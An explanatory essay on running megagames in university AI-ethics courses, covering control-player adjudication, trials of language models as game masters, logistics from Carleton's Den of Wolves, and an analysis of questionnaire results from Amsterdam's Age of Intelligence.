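When an action depends on what other players do, the control player can ask them instead of guessing. In *Anatomy of a control decision*, Vince explains how he handled a coup inside the British team in *Terra Invicta*, a 40-player game about an alien arrival. The defence chief and the diplomat wanted to overthrow the prime minister and two other ministers.

Vince used dice to decide whether the plotters seized London's broadcasting stations, and the attempt failed. The plotters also hoped to use UN peacekeepers, so he went to the UN room and had the council decide who commanded them. The Secretary-General recalled the force. For the move on Downing Street, Vince asked the prime minister whether he would admit extra guards "for his own protection". The prime minister agreed and was promptly arrested. A Russian unit that the plotters had borrowed then took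 him to Moscow on secret orders from its own commander.

Another minister tried to escape to a safe house that he said the aliens had provided. Vince checked with the alien team, who knew nothing about it, so the plotters caught him. Vince checked every claimed alliance this way, and each disagreement among the plotters' supposed allies counted against their plan. Afterwards he asked the deposed ministers whether they were happy with how their games would continue. He offered the captured minister a new character, but the minister declined.

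The method suits an AI game well. If a company says that a health ministry has promised it patient records, the control player can ask the ministry. If the ministry remembers a narrower promise, the two teams have discovered a problem with consent without a rule prompting them. Because the method takes time, Vince reserves it for conflicts between players. With 40 people to look after, he can't spend ten minutes on an action that needs only a quick roll.

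### What world events are for

World events change conditions for many teams at once. This is useful for teaching because players spend most of the day in separate conversations. A world event gives them a shared problem, so the debrief can start by comparing how teams responded.

The cyberattack that grounded air traffic was an event of this kind, and it forced teams to change their strategies, according to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. A teacher could ask afterwards which agreements still held after the attack, and whether those were the ones the teams had written down. The attack also gives players a concrete example of technical robustness, which is easy to overlook when they are busy with privacy and bias.

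The account gives no in-game cause for the attack. If Master Control had traced it to a company that had skimped on security, players could have seen it as a consequence of an earlier choice. An unexplained attack teaches them to adapt, but not why systems become vulnerable. The personal-data check is more closely tied to players' actions, since only those who use personal data have to pay.

Events can also spoil a game. A reader commented on Wallman's site that scripted changes often frustrate players when they invalidate their plans, because this takes away their influence. Giving a round's notice, as with the data check, reduces this problem, and so does telling only one person. Vince told the Russian commander, who had been spying on Britain, that a coup was imminent, which gave the commander a secret to trade. In an AI game, Master Control could tell a journalist that a company's product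 has failed a safety test and let the journalist decide what to do with the news.

Events also help control the pace. Wallman listens for the "buzz" of the room and takes a flat mood in the early afternoon as a sign of trouble. Game masters can respond by simply giving some teams extra money or, more drastically, by rearranging the teams or setting new objectives.

### When to end play

*Age of Intelligence* has no winning condition, so Master Control decides when it is over. Palha and Webb report that Marc Seutter, the lead referee of *De Bello Gallico*, cancelled the last of seven rounds because the Romans had clearly lost. In a course, ending early could leave more time for the debrief. But a player who has spent two hours preparing a surprise may not think the outcome is settled, so it is worth first asking the control players whether anyone has a major plan under way.

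Game masters also have a reason not to announce which round is the last. A company that knows the game is about to end can break a promise to a government without losing future business. Players who don't know when the game will end have more reason to keep their agreements, as firms and states that expect to meet again usually do. But announcing the last round may push a team to make a hard decision it has been putting off.

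### Fixed rules, free judgement or a mixture

Military wargamers have argued about adjudication for two centuries. In the 1820s, the Prussian game Kriegsspiel used tables and dice to work out, for example, the effect of a cannon on a line of infantry. By the 1870s, many umpires found the rules too slow and used their own judgement instead. This "free" Kriegsspiel needed an umpire who knew how to run it, and *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) quotes the complaint that "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!"

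Wargamers now speak of rigid adjudication, in which set rules determine the result; free adjudication, in which the game master decides from experience; and semi-rigid adjudication, in which the rules give a result that the game master may change. The three methods compare roughly as follows for a classroom megagame:

| Method | Consistency | Speed | Room for invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | high, since the same action gets the same odds at every table | quick if the rules are short, slow if they need many tables | little, since the rules can't cover every idea |
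| Free judgement | low unless the control players think alike | quick with confident control players, slow when teams dispute rulings | most |
| Mixture | fairly high if control players keep their changes small | usually quick, with pauses for unusual plans | considerable |

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how consistent the methods are, using AI models as the game masters. He took 378 player actions from nine runs of a scripted exercise and kept the dice rolls the same, so an outcome could change only if the ruling did. When a model ruled on the same actions a second time, it changed 14 to 16% of the outcomes if it set the odds freely, but only 3 to 6% if it started from a rulebook figure and adjusted it. In a game with 45 rulings, that would be about seven changed outcomes compared with two.

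Epstein's paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and people may vary more or less than AI models do. The direction of the result is unsurprising, as Epstein acknowledges, because anyone who starts from a fixed number will tend to stay near it. Consistent rulings can also be wrong, since a rulebook that rates the danger of a data leak too low will do so every time.

The Amsterdam game is closest to free judgement, with dice added. One player liked being free to invent alternatives without strict rules, while another sometimes froze because everything was possible. Wallman has seen games run on control's judgement alone and considers them risky, because they need a tight, experienced team who agree on what is reasonable. He prefers basic rules that control can build on. University volunteers are unlikely to have refereed together before, so his advice applies even more to them.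 A card with three target numbers and an example plan for each would probably be enough. Designers can also set other parts of the game in advance, as Intelligence Rising, a role-play about AI races, does with its technology tree.

For the few rulings that affect the whole room, several control players could decide together. Epstein describes a method from the wargame designer Tom Mouat in which everyone estimates the odds independently, then reveals their estimate at the same time. Groups of fewer than about twenty take the median, so one extreme opinion has little effect. Mouat also records the spread of the estimates, since disagreement may be informative. This method is too slow for ordinary actions when nine rounds must fit into an afternoon, but it could work for a decision by the world council.

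Control players will make mistakes under any method. Wallman doesn't normally reverse a result once control has announced it, because that would disrupt the story, but he advises admitting major errors and agreeing on an explanation with the players. In a class, if a control player misstates the AI Act, the result can stand until the end of the game, but the teacher has to correct the mistake in the debrief. Game masters' biases are harder to notice than errors like this.

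### Language models as game masters

A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, might help with the shortage of experienced game masters, since it can respond to almost any plan that players write down. In November 2024, Dean Cooper-Cunningham presented a role-play on peace negotiations in which a generative AI tool was the game master, in the University of Copenhagen's *Let AI be the gamemaster of your academic teaching*. A year later, the NATO Joint Warfare Centre held its first AI-enabled wargame to find out whether people and AI could run one together, according to its *From Strategy to Code* (2025).

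Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield describe a trial in a few seminars at the US Army War College, where students planned for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan over three days. Teachers gave a language model both sides' written plans along with the course material, and it identified where the plans conflicted and recommended an outcome. For large battles, the teachers decided the result themselves and used the model to estimate losses.

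The model occasionally invented facts, which the instructors had to edit out. Their first system, supplied by the government, kept freezing and losing information, so they switched to commercial chatbots. The instructors also gave the model no criteria for judging the plans. It weighed risk against decisiveness, coordination between different kinds of forces, and work with allies. These criteria roughly matched the curriculum, but the instructors hadn't chosen them, and students couldn't have known about them in advance.

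Spahr and colleagues call the results "universally positive" but give no figures. Their students received detailed reports 30 to 60 minutes after a first spoken briefing. That delay is acceptable in a three-day exercise, but in *Age of Intelligence* the reports would have arrived at least a round late.

In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) replaced the human game master with an automated one in a simplified version of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. Nine experienced players tried it. Most thought it kept to the theme and told a coherent story, but six said their choices had little or no effect, five said it mostly failed to understand what they intended, and eight encountered strange behaviour. The system worked from a summary of the plot and only the last three phases of play, which may be why earlier choices had so little effect. It also used small or older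 models, so newer ones might well do better. But a megagame would lose most of its educational purpose if players' choices didn't affect what happened.

Models also tend to be too generous to players. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on whether actions in a horror role-playing game required a dice roll. On average, the models let players succeed without a roll in about 9% of the cases that needed one, and almost never required an unnecessary roll. They made more of these mistakes when the player's description included plausible-sounding but irrelevant reasoning, and newer models were not reliably better. This would be a serious fault in a game about AI ethics, because a company could get its product approved with a confident paragraph about safety that a good control player should question.

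One player's account of a crisis game suggests that a model could still help by writing the news. *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?*, in Wargaming Weekly, describes how the player led the United States through a zombie outbreak on a platform with AI adjudication. He submitted his moves in writing and received the results as a news feed, with seven headlines in the first turn and fourteen in the second. Producing that much news by hand would have overwhelmed Hon and his colleague at *Watch the Skies*. The player's two proposals for joint task forces, one with Southeast Asian countries and one with the African Union, both succeeded at once. Two moves are too few to tell whether that reflected good diplomacy or a generous referee.

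War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* also objects that people often accept a computer model's result without question, whereas players can question a human adjudicator's reasoning and have the ruling adjusted. Human oversight is one of the seven principles that *Age of Intelligence* is meant to teach, so a game whose players accepted whatever an AI ruled would teach it poorly. A class would do better to follow the War College's arrangement for large battles, in which people decide who wins and the software works out the details for them to check.

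## What does it take to run one in a course?

Besides finding good game masters, the organiser has to choose a game, book a room, print hundreds of cards, fill the seats and look after the players. Tsang did all this twice at Carleton University for *Den of Wolves*, the spaceship game he used in his course on multiagent systems. Its players must share scarce food, water and fuel while enemies pursue their fleet. *Den of Wolves* isn't about AI governance, but a game on that subject would involve the same jobs.

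### Buying a game or making one

Tsang bought *Den of Wolves* because reviews and experienced facilitators had recommended it as easy to prepare and run, and his course already covered the allocation of scarce resources. According to Megagame Assembly's *Den of Wolves*, an entry on a website for megagame organisers, the licence and materials cost £200, and the total before hiring a room is about £350 to £500. With all 41 places filled, that is £9 to £12 a player. But a bought game may not last long in one course. The second year's students heard stories from the first year and then found a central solution to the fleet's shortages, so Tsang had to choose a different game for the third year.

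A teacher who wants a game about AI may have to make one, which takes far more time than running an existing one. The slide deck *Megagames* budgets at least €1,150 for the venue, materials and administration, plus 40 hours of production and more than 150 hours of design, or about five weeks of full-time work. The Amsterdam team had eight members and a grant, and Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences says in its final evaluation that it couldn't have developed *Age of Intelligence* without the money. The project promised teachers an implementation handbook on its home page, *Megagames as a Methodology to Enhance Global Awareness (MEGA)*, but the evaluation doesn't list one among the deliverables.

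Making a game also means starting early. In *The Megagame Control Team (Part 1)*, Wallman starts at least three months before the event by sending an outline to other designers, and he tests parts of the game before he announces it. He sends players the handbook two weeks before and allows no design changes in the last week. Three months is most of a semester, so a teacher would need a working game before the course begins.

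### Materials and briefings

*Den of Wolves* comes as files to print. The game needs about 300 cards, 350 foam-board tokens, a large map and roughly a thousand counters, such as poker chips. Tsang allows two afternoons for printing and sorting, and more if the organiser wants to laminate things or add name tags.

Before the day, every ship's crew received its own briefing describing the ship and its goals. Wallman recommends giving each team at least three objectives, one of them easy. He also warns that separate briefings must be consistent. If a minister's sheet mentions that a company once leaked patient records, the company's players need to know about the leak too. Organisers can hand out personal briefings on the day itself, in case someone with an important role drops out.

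Organisers can't count on players having read all this. The players Palha and Webb met at the game about Gaul had hardly prepared. A course has an advantage over a hobby club because the teacher can spend part of the previous class going through the rules. Players tell Wallman that worked examples are a great help, so that class would be a good place to work through one.

### Filling forty seats

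Carleton's course had about 30 students a year, too few to fill the 40 to 43 places in Tsang's game. The game was optional and ran on a weekend. Tsang mentioned it in the syllabus and at the start of the course, then again three weeks beforehand, when he had a room and a registration system. Over the two years, 42 of 58 students took part, 23 in the first and 19 in the second, a high turnout for an event that took a full day of their free time.

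Tsang sold the remaining places to the public and kept a short list of alternates. He priced tickets so that the event broke even, and students registered free with a code. He usually put students on teams together and gave the most specialised roles to members of the public, so that students would face fairly similar situations.

Tsang believes outsiders made the game less predictable in a useful way. Only seven students answered his survey, and five appreciated having the public there while two did not. For a game about AI, a teacher could invite people who deal with the subject at work, such as a data-protection officer or a software developer. They would ask harder questions than most students, though one confident professional could easily take over a team of three.

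Alternates matter because an empty seat can change the game. In Megagame Coalition's *AAR*, a player recalls a session of *Den of Wolves* where far fewer people came than expected and many had to take two roles. On the flagship, one person was both second-in-command and head of the fighter wing. In a course, if one student plays both the health minister and the finance minister, nobody on the team has to argue about what patient privacy is worth.

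### Finding control players

Tsang ran the game with three volunteers from a local megagame club, one of them an expert facilitator. They trained by reading the files and joining two video calls, mainly about logistics. A team without an expert would need more training. Megagame Assembly's *How to run a megagame* recommends taking control players through a couple of turns online and letting them ask what kinds of events the organiser will allow. For an AI game, I would add a short exercise in which everyone judges the same three company plans separately and then compares the odds they gave.

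When choosing control players, Wallman looks for good listeners who like telling stories, and he finds that people who have run role-playing games start with an advantage. He considers knowledge of the subject less important for most control players. In a course on AI ethics, one person who knows the AI Act well would probably be enough, if all the others can consult that person.

The number of control players needed depends partly on the rules. Amsterdam used one per team plus Master Control, or about six for thirty people, while Carleton ran a game for more than forty with four. *Den of Wolves* probably needs fewer because its written rules settle many routine questions. For instance, one card shows that one untrained crew member can produce six units of water, so nobody has to judge whether the plan is plausible. A teacher with few helpers would therefore do better to choose a game with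 more written rules, or to add rules to an existing one.

Volunteers give up a whole day, and Megagame Assembly advises organisers not to charge them and to buy them a drink afterwards if they can afford it. However, the NZLARPS listing for a *Den of Wolves* game in Wellington, New Zealand, gives a price of $15 for control players and $30 for most others. A university could also recruit students who played the year before, since they would know the game and cost nothing.

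### On the day

The Wellington game ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. At Carleton the facilitators arrived early to arrange the tables and sort the cards. The room had a labelled area for each ship and each shared activity, with a no-entry sign where players weren't allowed. A brief welcome was enough to start play. Hiring a room is usually the largest expense, according to Megagame Assembly, so a teacher who can use a university building for free saves a lot.

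Play alternated between a phase when players moved around and negotiated and a phase when teams talked among themselves. The facilitators used the team phase to plan the next attack or crisis together. The Amsterdam control players, who had nobody to talk to while their teams were away negotiating, could have used that time to do the same.

Tsang chose a part of the campus that wheelchair users could reach, and offered an independent assignment to students who couldn't take part or didn't want to. Forty people talking at once can be exhausting for someone who is hard of hearing or finds crowds difficult, and some students dislike acting. If a game counts towards a grade, these students need another way to earn it. Tsang also graded students on how well they explained their decisions afterwards, so doing badly in the game didn't lower anyone's grade.

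One of Carleton's facilitators served as safety officer and could step out of the game to talk to any player who seemed stressed or upset. In larger games, Tsang recommends making this somebody's main job. Wallman asks every control player to watch for people who have stopped taking part. The remedy depends on the cause. A player who is out of their depth may need a suggestion about whom to talk to, one with a dull role may need a new one, and one who slept badly may only want sympathy. When two players quarrel, he suggests a short break from the game. He also warns control players against mocking anyone, because they hold more power than the players. This warning applies even more to a control player who will later mark the players' essays.

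Tsang announced the end at the start of a round, without warning, to avoid a scramble in the last turn. In the first year the fleet had just split in two when the game ended, and several students would have liked to play on and see what happened to each half. After each game the facilitators thanked everyone and reminded them that they were leaving their tense roles. Megagamers call this de-roling, and it takes only a minute. It makes most sense before the debrief, since a student who is still angry with "the minister" may otherwise start by accusing a classmate.

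### The debrief

A debrief is necessary because no player or game master has seen the whole game. Suppose a company's health-monitoring product has leaked patients' records. The company's players know that they saved money on security, but may not know who told the press. The journalist knows who told her, but not why. The government's players know only that their citizens' trust has fallen, and the control player knows that the plan needed a 9 and the dice came up 8. The teacher can write these events on a whiteboard in the order they happened, so everyone sees how one led to another.

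Players should then learn what was hidden from them. In *Age of Intelligence*, this includes the sealed goals, any secret deals, and the reasons and odds behind the most important rulings. Control players should also explain which world events they had planned and which were responses to a team's actions.

AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends recapping the key events, asking what went well and what could improve, and not blaming individuals. The last rule needs some care in a game where players are allowed to betray one another. A teacher can ask what made the betrayal attractive without asking the student to apologise for it. Questions for an AI game might include:

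- What did your team know when it made this decision, and who in the room knew more?
- What did you think the other side had promised, and what did they think?
- Which safeguard did you give up, and what did you get for it?
- What would you have done if you had known the other teams' goals?
- What would the AI Act have required of you?

Carleton's debrief was an informal conversation over snacks. Hobby players often hold theirs in a bar, which Megagame Assembly calls "the real debrief". Informal talk is a good way to swap stories, but a quiet student can easily miss the part that matters to them, and nobody is responsible for correcting mistakes about the subject. Megagame Assembly also notes that players who fill in a feedback form straight after a game may be exhausted or very emotional, which is probably true in a discussion too. I think a course should hold a short debrief on the day,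 while people still remember who said what, and a longer one in the next class.

Most research on debriefs comes from other settings. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) did a meta-analysis of studies of debriefing in work and training. *Debriefs*, a later review, cites it for the claim that well-conducted debriefs can improve a team's effectiveness by 25%. This is encouraging, but the figure is for team performance, whereas a class plays a megagame once to understand a subject.

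Studies of students are smaller, and their results conflict. *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning* reports a randomised trial with 28 midwifery students, who practised reviving newborn babies in a screen-based simulation. Those who had a computer debriefing after each scenario scored higher on non-technical skills in the first session than those who had none. In a master's thesis, *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, Cradick (2014) found that structured debriefs did not improve the performance of college discussion groups overall, but did not consider the evidence conclusive.

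These studies don't show how much of what players learn in a megagame comes from the debrief. Testing this would require some classes to play without one, and few teachers would want to skip it.

### Would the players use it themselves?

Palha and colleagues asked the 28 people who answered their questionnaire after *Age of Intelligence* whether they would use a megagame in their own study, teaching or other work. Six said yes, sixteen had doubts and six said no.

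Those who said yes mostly wanted to use the game as an introduction to AI and ethics, an active lesson or an icebreaker. One person from a technology company would use it with firms considering AI, alongside workshops on the business case. The doubters worried about how long the game takes, how much work it is to organise, and how hard it would be to adapt to their own subject. One thought the return was "a bit low" for the time and resources. A teacher feared the game would be too difficult for their students.

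The six refusals are weaker evidence about the format, because most came from people who taught in secondary schools or had no role in education. One teacher objected that a megagame takes too many people and too much time. All 28 had chosen to spend an afternoon on a role-play, so lecturers in general are probably less keen. Palha and colleagues conclude that teachers see the format as little more than a way to introduce a topic. If so, five weeks of design work is hard to justify unless several courses share the game.

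### Shorter and simpler versions

The easiest option for a teacher short of time is a 50-minute demonstration like the one held in October 2024. Eight of the ten people who filled in Bouwer's questionnaire were satisfied with it, and one spectator suggested using the format in the week when new students arrive. It would work well then, or as a way for a teacher to persuade colleagues to try a full game. But its two rounds leave little time for consequences to develop.

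Sample rounds would make the game easier to start. The teacher who thought it was too hard suggested showing two rounds on video, which the team would only need to record once. The video should use a product that isn't in the game, or many students will copy it. The game could also start with fewer rules and add one new resource per round, as the October player proposed. Data raises most of the privacy questions, so an AI game that begins with money alone should add data in the second round.

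Neither change reduces the number of people needed, but smaller versions do. Conpulsion's *Den of Wolves*, a listing for a games convention in Edinburgh in April 2026, describes a three-hour version for 18 players, which would fit a seminar group and a free afternoon. However, 18 people can nearly all talk to each other, so the game loses part of what makes it a megagame.

Palha and colleagues think the length of the Amsterdam game was crucial because it gave players time to get past their early confusion. But a commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* who had played both *The Endgame*, which took an hour and a half, and an AI wargame of more than six hours felt they had "maybe learned approximately as much" from each. That is one person's impression, and someone who joins two AI wargames probably gets past the confusion faster than a student does. For most courses, a three-hour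 game for 20 to 25 players, with the rules taught in the class before, seems the best compromise. If the game runs late, it is better to drop a round than to shorten the debrief.

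## What did players of the Amsterdam game learn?

Of the 28 people who filled in the questionnaire after *Age of Intelligence*, 11 said they had learned something about AI and ethics, 10 a little and 7 nothing. Nobody reported learning a lot. These are the players' own estimates, because nobody tested what they knew before or after the game.

### Twenty-eight questionnaires

Palha and colleagues studied how universities can use megagames to create immersive experiences that teach people about global issues. They looked at both how and what people learned. The game's designers hoped players would practise skills such as negotiation, critical thinking and collaboration, and become more aware of ethical principles, risk categories and ways to reduce the risks of AI.

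The team chose a phenomenological method, meaning they studied what the experience was like for the players. This suits the question of how people learn in a megagame, because players can describe what absorbed or confused them. It is less suited to finding out what they learned, so the team added multiple-choice questions on AI and ethics.

The questionnaire's 22 questions covered the participants' background and reasons for coming, their satisfaction, what they liked and disliked, when they felt engaged or disengaged, what they thought they had learned, and whether they would use a megagame themselves. Two of the thirty participants didn't answer, but even if both had learned nothing, the share who learned nothing would rise only from 25% to 30%.

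The researchers analysed the open answers person by person, then compared them across the group. They labelled passages with codes, grouped the codes into categories, and grouped the categories into five themes. Two researchers coded part of the material separately and discussed their differences until they agreed. Palha then coded all of it, and Erwin van Crasbeek reviewed the coding. The researchers give no figure for how often the first two coders agreed, and note that some methodologists doubt that such figures matter in interpretive work.

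All four authors were on the project team that made the game, according to the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences project page. This is common in small educational projects, and they published the unfavourable comments. But someone with no stake in the game might have grouped the comments differently, and participants may have been kinder because they knew the organisers would read their forms.

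### Absorbed, confused or both

The first theme, "immersive", is about enjoyment. One player "had a blast", and another said they felt motivated throughout. Others enjoyed the role-play and the way the story developed. One was slightly disappointed because it took too long to get into the game.

Palha and colleagues group what players found educational under the theme "learnful". Players mentioned meeting different points of view, and some found the role-play realistic. They felt most engaged when researching an application, writing a proposal, negotiating or defending a plan. One player described having to work out what would benefit the country most when dealing with companies and the press, and thinking about how a decision would affect millions of people. This is close to what the designers hoped for, because the player was weighing a technology as someone responsible for others.

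The evidence that the game encouraged critical thinking is weaker. The paper illustrates it with one person's comment about thinking up positive and negative consequences of the players' actions and innovations. Another part of the paper shows that this person was a control player, whose job included thinking up consequences, so the comment is about refereeing, not playing. This person also said that the game gets people thinking about AI and that its resources largely matched reality. A teacher could take this as a reason to let some students act as control players, but it is weak evidence about the students on the teams.

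Working with other people was the most engaging part of the game. Players met new people, helped their teammates and made deals with other teams, and one felt most involved when cooperating with other countries to prevent a war. However, a game on another subject, such as Roman Gaul, might have been just as engaging. Players may have practised a useful skill by cooperating, but enjoying it doesn't show that they understand AI any better.

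The last two themes contain most of the complaints, and one of them is complexity. One player called the game chaotic "in a good way", while another found it nice but overwhelming. Many had trouble understanding the rules, deciding what mattered most and developing their first products. Some of this difficulty eased over time, but one player lost interest later, as the game became too overwhelming and negotiation got harder.

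The other theme covers freedom, uncertainty and the confidence that comes from making progress. Some players liked inventing their own solutions. Others felt unprepared, either because they found the rules unclear or because they thought they knew too little about AI. The second complaint is awkward, since teachers mostly see the format as a way to introduce a topic. The player who sometimes froze because everything was possible thought that examples and more guidance would have helped.

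The player who asked for a dashboard disliked the complexity and not knowing how things were going, but most liked the freedom and the amount of background information. Another became engaged about halfway through the game, after working out what the role involved. That supports the paper's case for a long game, but the experience of the player who lost interest as negotiations became harder suggests that a long game can also wear people out.

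The paper doesn't report how many people made each kind of comment, so readers can't tell whether the absorbed players outnumbered the overwhelmed ones. It uses the themes to build a working definition of learning in a megagame, in which social interaction motivates players to keep going, think critically and gain knowledge. The comments support the part about motivation, but the multiple-choice answers are better evidence for the part about knowledge.

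### Ten statements about AI and ethics

Nineteen people described what they had learned in more detail. Some mentioned concerns about data, the many sides of the problem, and the difficulty of reconciling ethics with production. Others mentioned the influence of the press and the risks of corruption. One was struck by how many different interests the parties had in data safety and regulation. Another had realised that a government must keep personal data safe as well as avoid misusing it.

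Players learned much more about how people and institutions behave when they have something to gain from AI than about how the technology works, as one would expect from a game built on negotiation.

Palha and colleagues also gave participants ten statements beginning with "I can", seven of them about the European Commission's principles. For each one, participants could agree, disagree or answer that they already had the knowledge. The results were published as percentages of all 28 respondents. The table below converts these into numbers of people and adds a column that leaves out those who said they already had the knowledge.

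| After the game, I can ... | Agree | Disagree | Already knew | Agreed, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| describe an ethical issue related to the environment | 11 | 2 | 15 | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| describe an issue related to privacy or data governance | 10 | 2 | 16 | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| explain a benefit and a disadvantage of AI from different perspectives in society | 11 | 4 | 13 | 11 of 15 (73%) |
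| describe an issue related to transparency | 12 | 6 | 10 | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| describe an issue related to technical robustness and safety | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| describe an issue related to human agency and oversight | 9 | 8 | 11 | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| describe an AI application that addresses a problem in society | 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| describe an issue related to accountability | 7 | 11 | 10 | 7 of 18 (39%) |
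| describe an issue related to diversity, non-discrimination or fairness | 6 | 10 | 12 | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| explain and justify ways to reduce the ethical risks of AI | 6 | 13 | 9 | 6 of 19 (32%) |

Transparency had the highest share of all respondents who agreed, at 43%, compared with 36% for privacy. But 16 of the 28 respondents already knew about privacy, so they had little to learn. Of the other 12, 10 agreed, as the last column shows. The results for the environment follow the same pattern.

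The results are poorer for fairness and accountability, where most of the people who didn't already have the knowledge disagreed. The statement on reducing ethical risks had the worst result. Only nine people said they already had this knowledge, the fewest for any statement, and 13 of the other 19 disagreed. Only seven people in the whole group reported learning nothing, so at least six of those 13 had learned something or a little from the game but still didn't feel able to explain how to reduce the risks.

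With groups this small, one person's answer changes a percentage by five to eight points, so small differences between rows mean nothing. The gap between the top two rows and the bottom three is probably too large to be explained by who happened to attend, though a second group might rank the middle rows differently.

The answers are also hard to interpret because the three options overlap. Someone who knew a little about privacy and learned more had no suitable option, and "disagree" could mean "I still can't do this" or "I didn't learn this here". Seven people disagreed that they could describe an AI application that addresses a problem in society, but only four disagreed that they could explain a benefit and a disadvantage of AI from different perspectives. At least three people therefore claimed they could do the second but not the first, though the first seems easier. They may have thought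 the first statement meant real applications, or they may have meant only that the game hadn't taught them any.

The ten statements don't cover all of the designers' goals. None is about the risk categories of the EU AI Act, and none is about negotiation, critical thinking or collaboration, so the open comments are the only evidence for those skills.

### Why privacy came across better than fairness

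The game's rules could plausibly explain the differences, though Palha and colleagues didn't test any explanation. Players did best on the issues that used up their resources during play. Data and energy were both cards that teams had to collect, trade and spend. Companies used data to develop products, and Master Control's check on personal data penalized careless use. Players had to find another energy card for every new application, so they could see during play that AI uses a lot of energy. The game may also have had an activist who campaigned for sustainable AI, but accounts of the role differ.

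No card represented fairness. A nation might buy software that assesses loan applications and wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. In the published description of the game, the nation's citizens have a single level of trust, so no separate group can lose out. A control player could raise the problem when the company presents its plan, but only if they thought of it. Designers could show unfairness by giving each nation two trust tracks, one for the majority and one for a minority, and letting some applications raise the first while lowering the second.

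Accountability has a similar problem. It depends on audits and redress, but the game had no roles for auditors, regulators, courts or citizens with complaints. Journalists could embarrass a company but could not provide redress. If a control player brought a complaint to a world council as an injured patient, teams would have a reason to decide in advance who is responsible when a product fails.

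Transparency is harder to explain because the published rules contain nothing that obviously rewards it. Players may have understood the word in its everyday sense. The designers were trying to teach the sense used in the guidelines, which concerns the workings of AI systems, such as how one reached a result. But a player who had watched journalists chase a secret deal might have thought of governments and companies being open about their plans. Participants didn't have to describe the issue they had in mind, so nobody can tell which sense the 12 who agreed meant.

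The result on reducing risks is the most surprising, because the game's central procedure required companies to explain to a control player how they would deal with ethical problems. One reason may be that only some participants did this. In the health-monitoring example, only the company has to give this explanation. Another reason may be that a player whose plan fails on a bad dice roll doesn't learn whether the safeguards were any good unless the control player explains.

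The statement was also more demanding than the others. To agree with it, participants had to feel able to "explain and justify" solutions to the different ethical risks of AI, whereas for each principle they only had to describe one issue. Someone with a good way to protect patients' records might still have disagreed because they had no answer to biased software. In either case, the teacher should use the debrief to return to two or three of the plans and ask the whole class what would have made them safer.

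### How much weight the answers can bear

The study's main weakness is that nobody measured what participants knew before they played. The option "I already had this knowledge" takes the place of an earlier test, but it relies on people remembering, after four hours of talking about AI, what they had known that morning. Some may feel they knew it all along, which would make the game look less effective than it was, while others may credit the game with something they only recalled during play, which would make it look more effective. There is no way to tell which error was larger.

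The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that playing caused the learning. Participants had background information and the overview at the research table to read. Someone who read the same material for an hour without negotiating might have given similar answers on privacy, and perhaps better ones on fairness.

The participants had chosen to come, so they were probably more interested in AI, games or both than an ordinary class would be. The authors don't report how many were students. Across all ten statements, 44% of the answers were "I already had this knowledge", which suggests a well-informed group. Beginners would have more to learn, so a first-year class might report larger gains. It might also include more people who feel they know too little about AI to take part, as some did in Amsterdam.

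At least three of the 28 respondents were control players, who spent the afternoon judging plans, and Palha and colleagues don't separate their answers from the others. Overall, 75% of respondents reported learning something or a little, and the control players' answers make little difference to that result. Without these three, the share would be between 72% and 84%, depending on what they answered. If all six control players filled in the form, the share among the other players would be between 68% and 95%, still a clear majority. Their answers could matter more for single statements. Only six people agreed that they could describe an issue of fairness, and it is unknown how many of them were control players.

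The most basic limit is that all these answers measure perceived learning, meaning what players say they learned rather than what a test shows they learned. A person can feel able to describe an ethical issue and then struggle to do so. One more line on the form could have asked players for such a description. The paper also doesn't mention a later follow-up, so there is no evidence about what players remembered a month afterwards.

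Even so, the negative answers are probably more reliable than the positive ones, because people who want to please the organisers have no reason to disagree with the statements on fairness, accountability and reducing risks. A wish to please also doesn't explain why nobody ticked the highest level of learning. A teacher who runs the game as Palha and colleagues describe it should plan to teach at least those three subjects in some other way.

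### The ten questionnaires from the pilot

Bouwer had already collected questionnaires from seven players and three observers at the 50-minute demonstration in October 2024. Four of the ten said the role-play was fun, and three players liked the freedom they had.

Seven of the ten agreed that they could give at least two examples of AI applications that solve problems in society. Seven also agreed that they could describe the benefits, costs and disadvantages of one application, though some added that they already knew about this. Only about half responded positively to the statements about being aware of environmental risks, being aware of different stakeholders' perspectives, and understanding how complex the ethical issues are. Most of the rest were neutral. Bouwer concluded that the demonstration was too short to achieve all the learning goals.

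The pilot's results don't separate what players learned from the game from what they already knew, so a fair comparison with December counts everyone who had the knowledge, whatever its source. In December, 21 of 28 people (75%) could describe an AI application that addresses a problem in society, compared with 70% who could give two examples after the pilot. For environmental issues, the figure was 26 of 28 in December and about half in October.

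The second difference may reflect the greater length of the December game, but the two groups were different people and answered differently worded statements. The pilot also offered a neutral answer, which the ten statements in December did not. Three of the ten people in October had only watched. Results on AI applications were similar after 50 minutes and after four hours, perhaps because most people who come to such events can already name an application.

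### Eleven interviews that could say more

The project team also interviewed 11 participants in the December game. In its final evaluation, Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences wrote that the analysis was still under way and would give a deeper understanding of how people learn with megagames. Palha and colleagues mention both questionnaires and semi-structured interviews in the abstract of their peer-reviewed paper, published in autumn 2025, but its results come only from the questionnaires.

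The organisers' account of the game day includes a little from the interviews. Players used the word "chaos", though not always as a complaint, and one remarked on how easily morals slip when there are material goals to achieve. The organisers also write that playing a role helped people to understand opposing viewpoints, but they quote nobody on this. They promised that the next post would cover how players' understanding of AI ethics had changed, but the next post in the series, the final evaluation, doesn't cover it.

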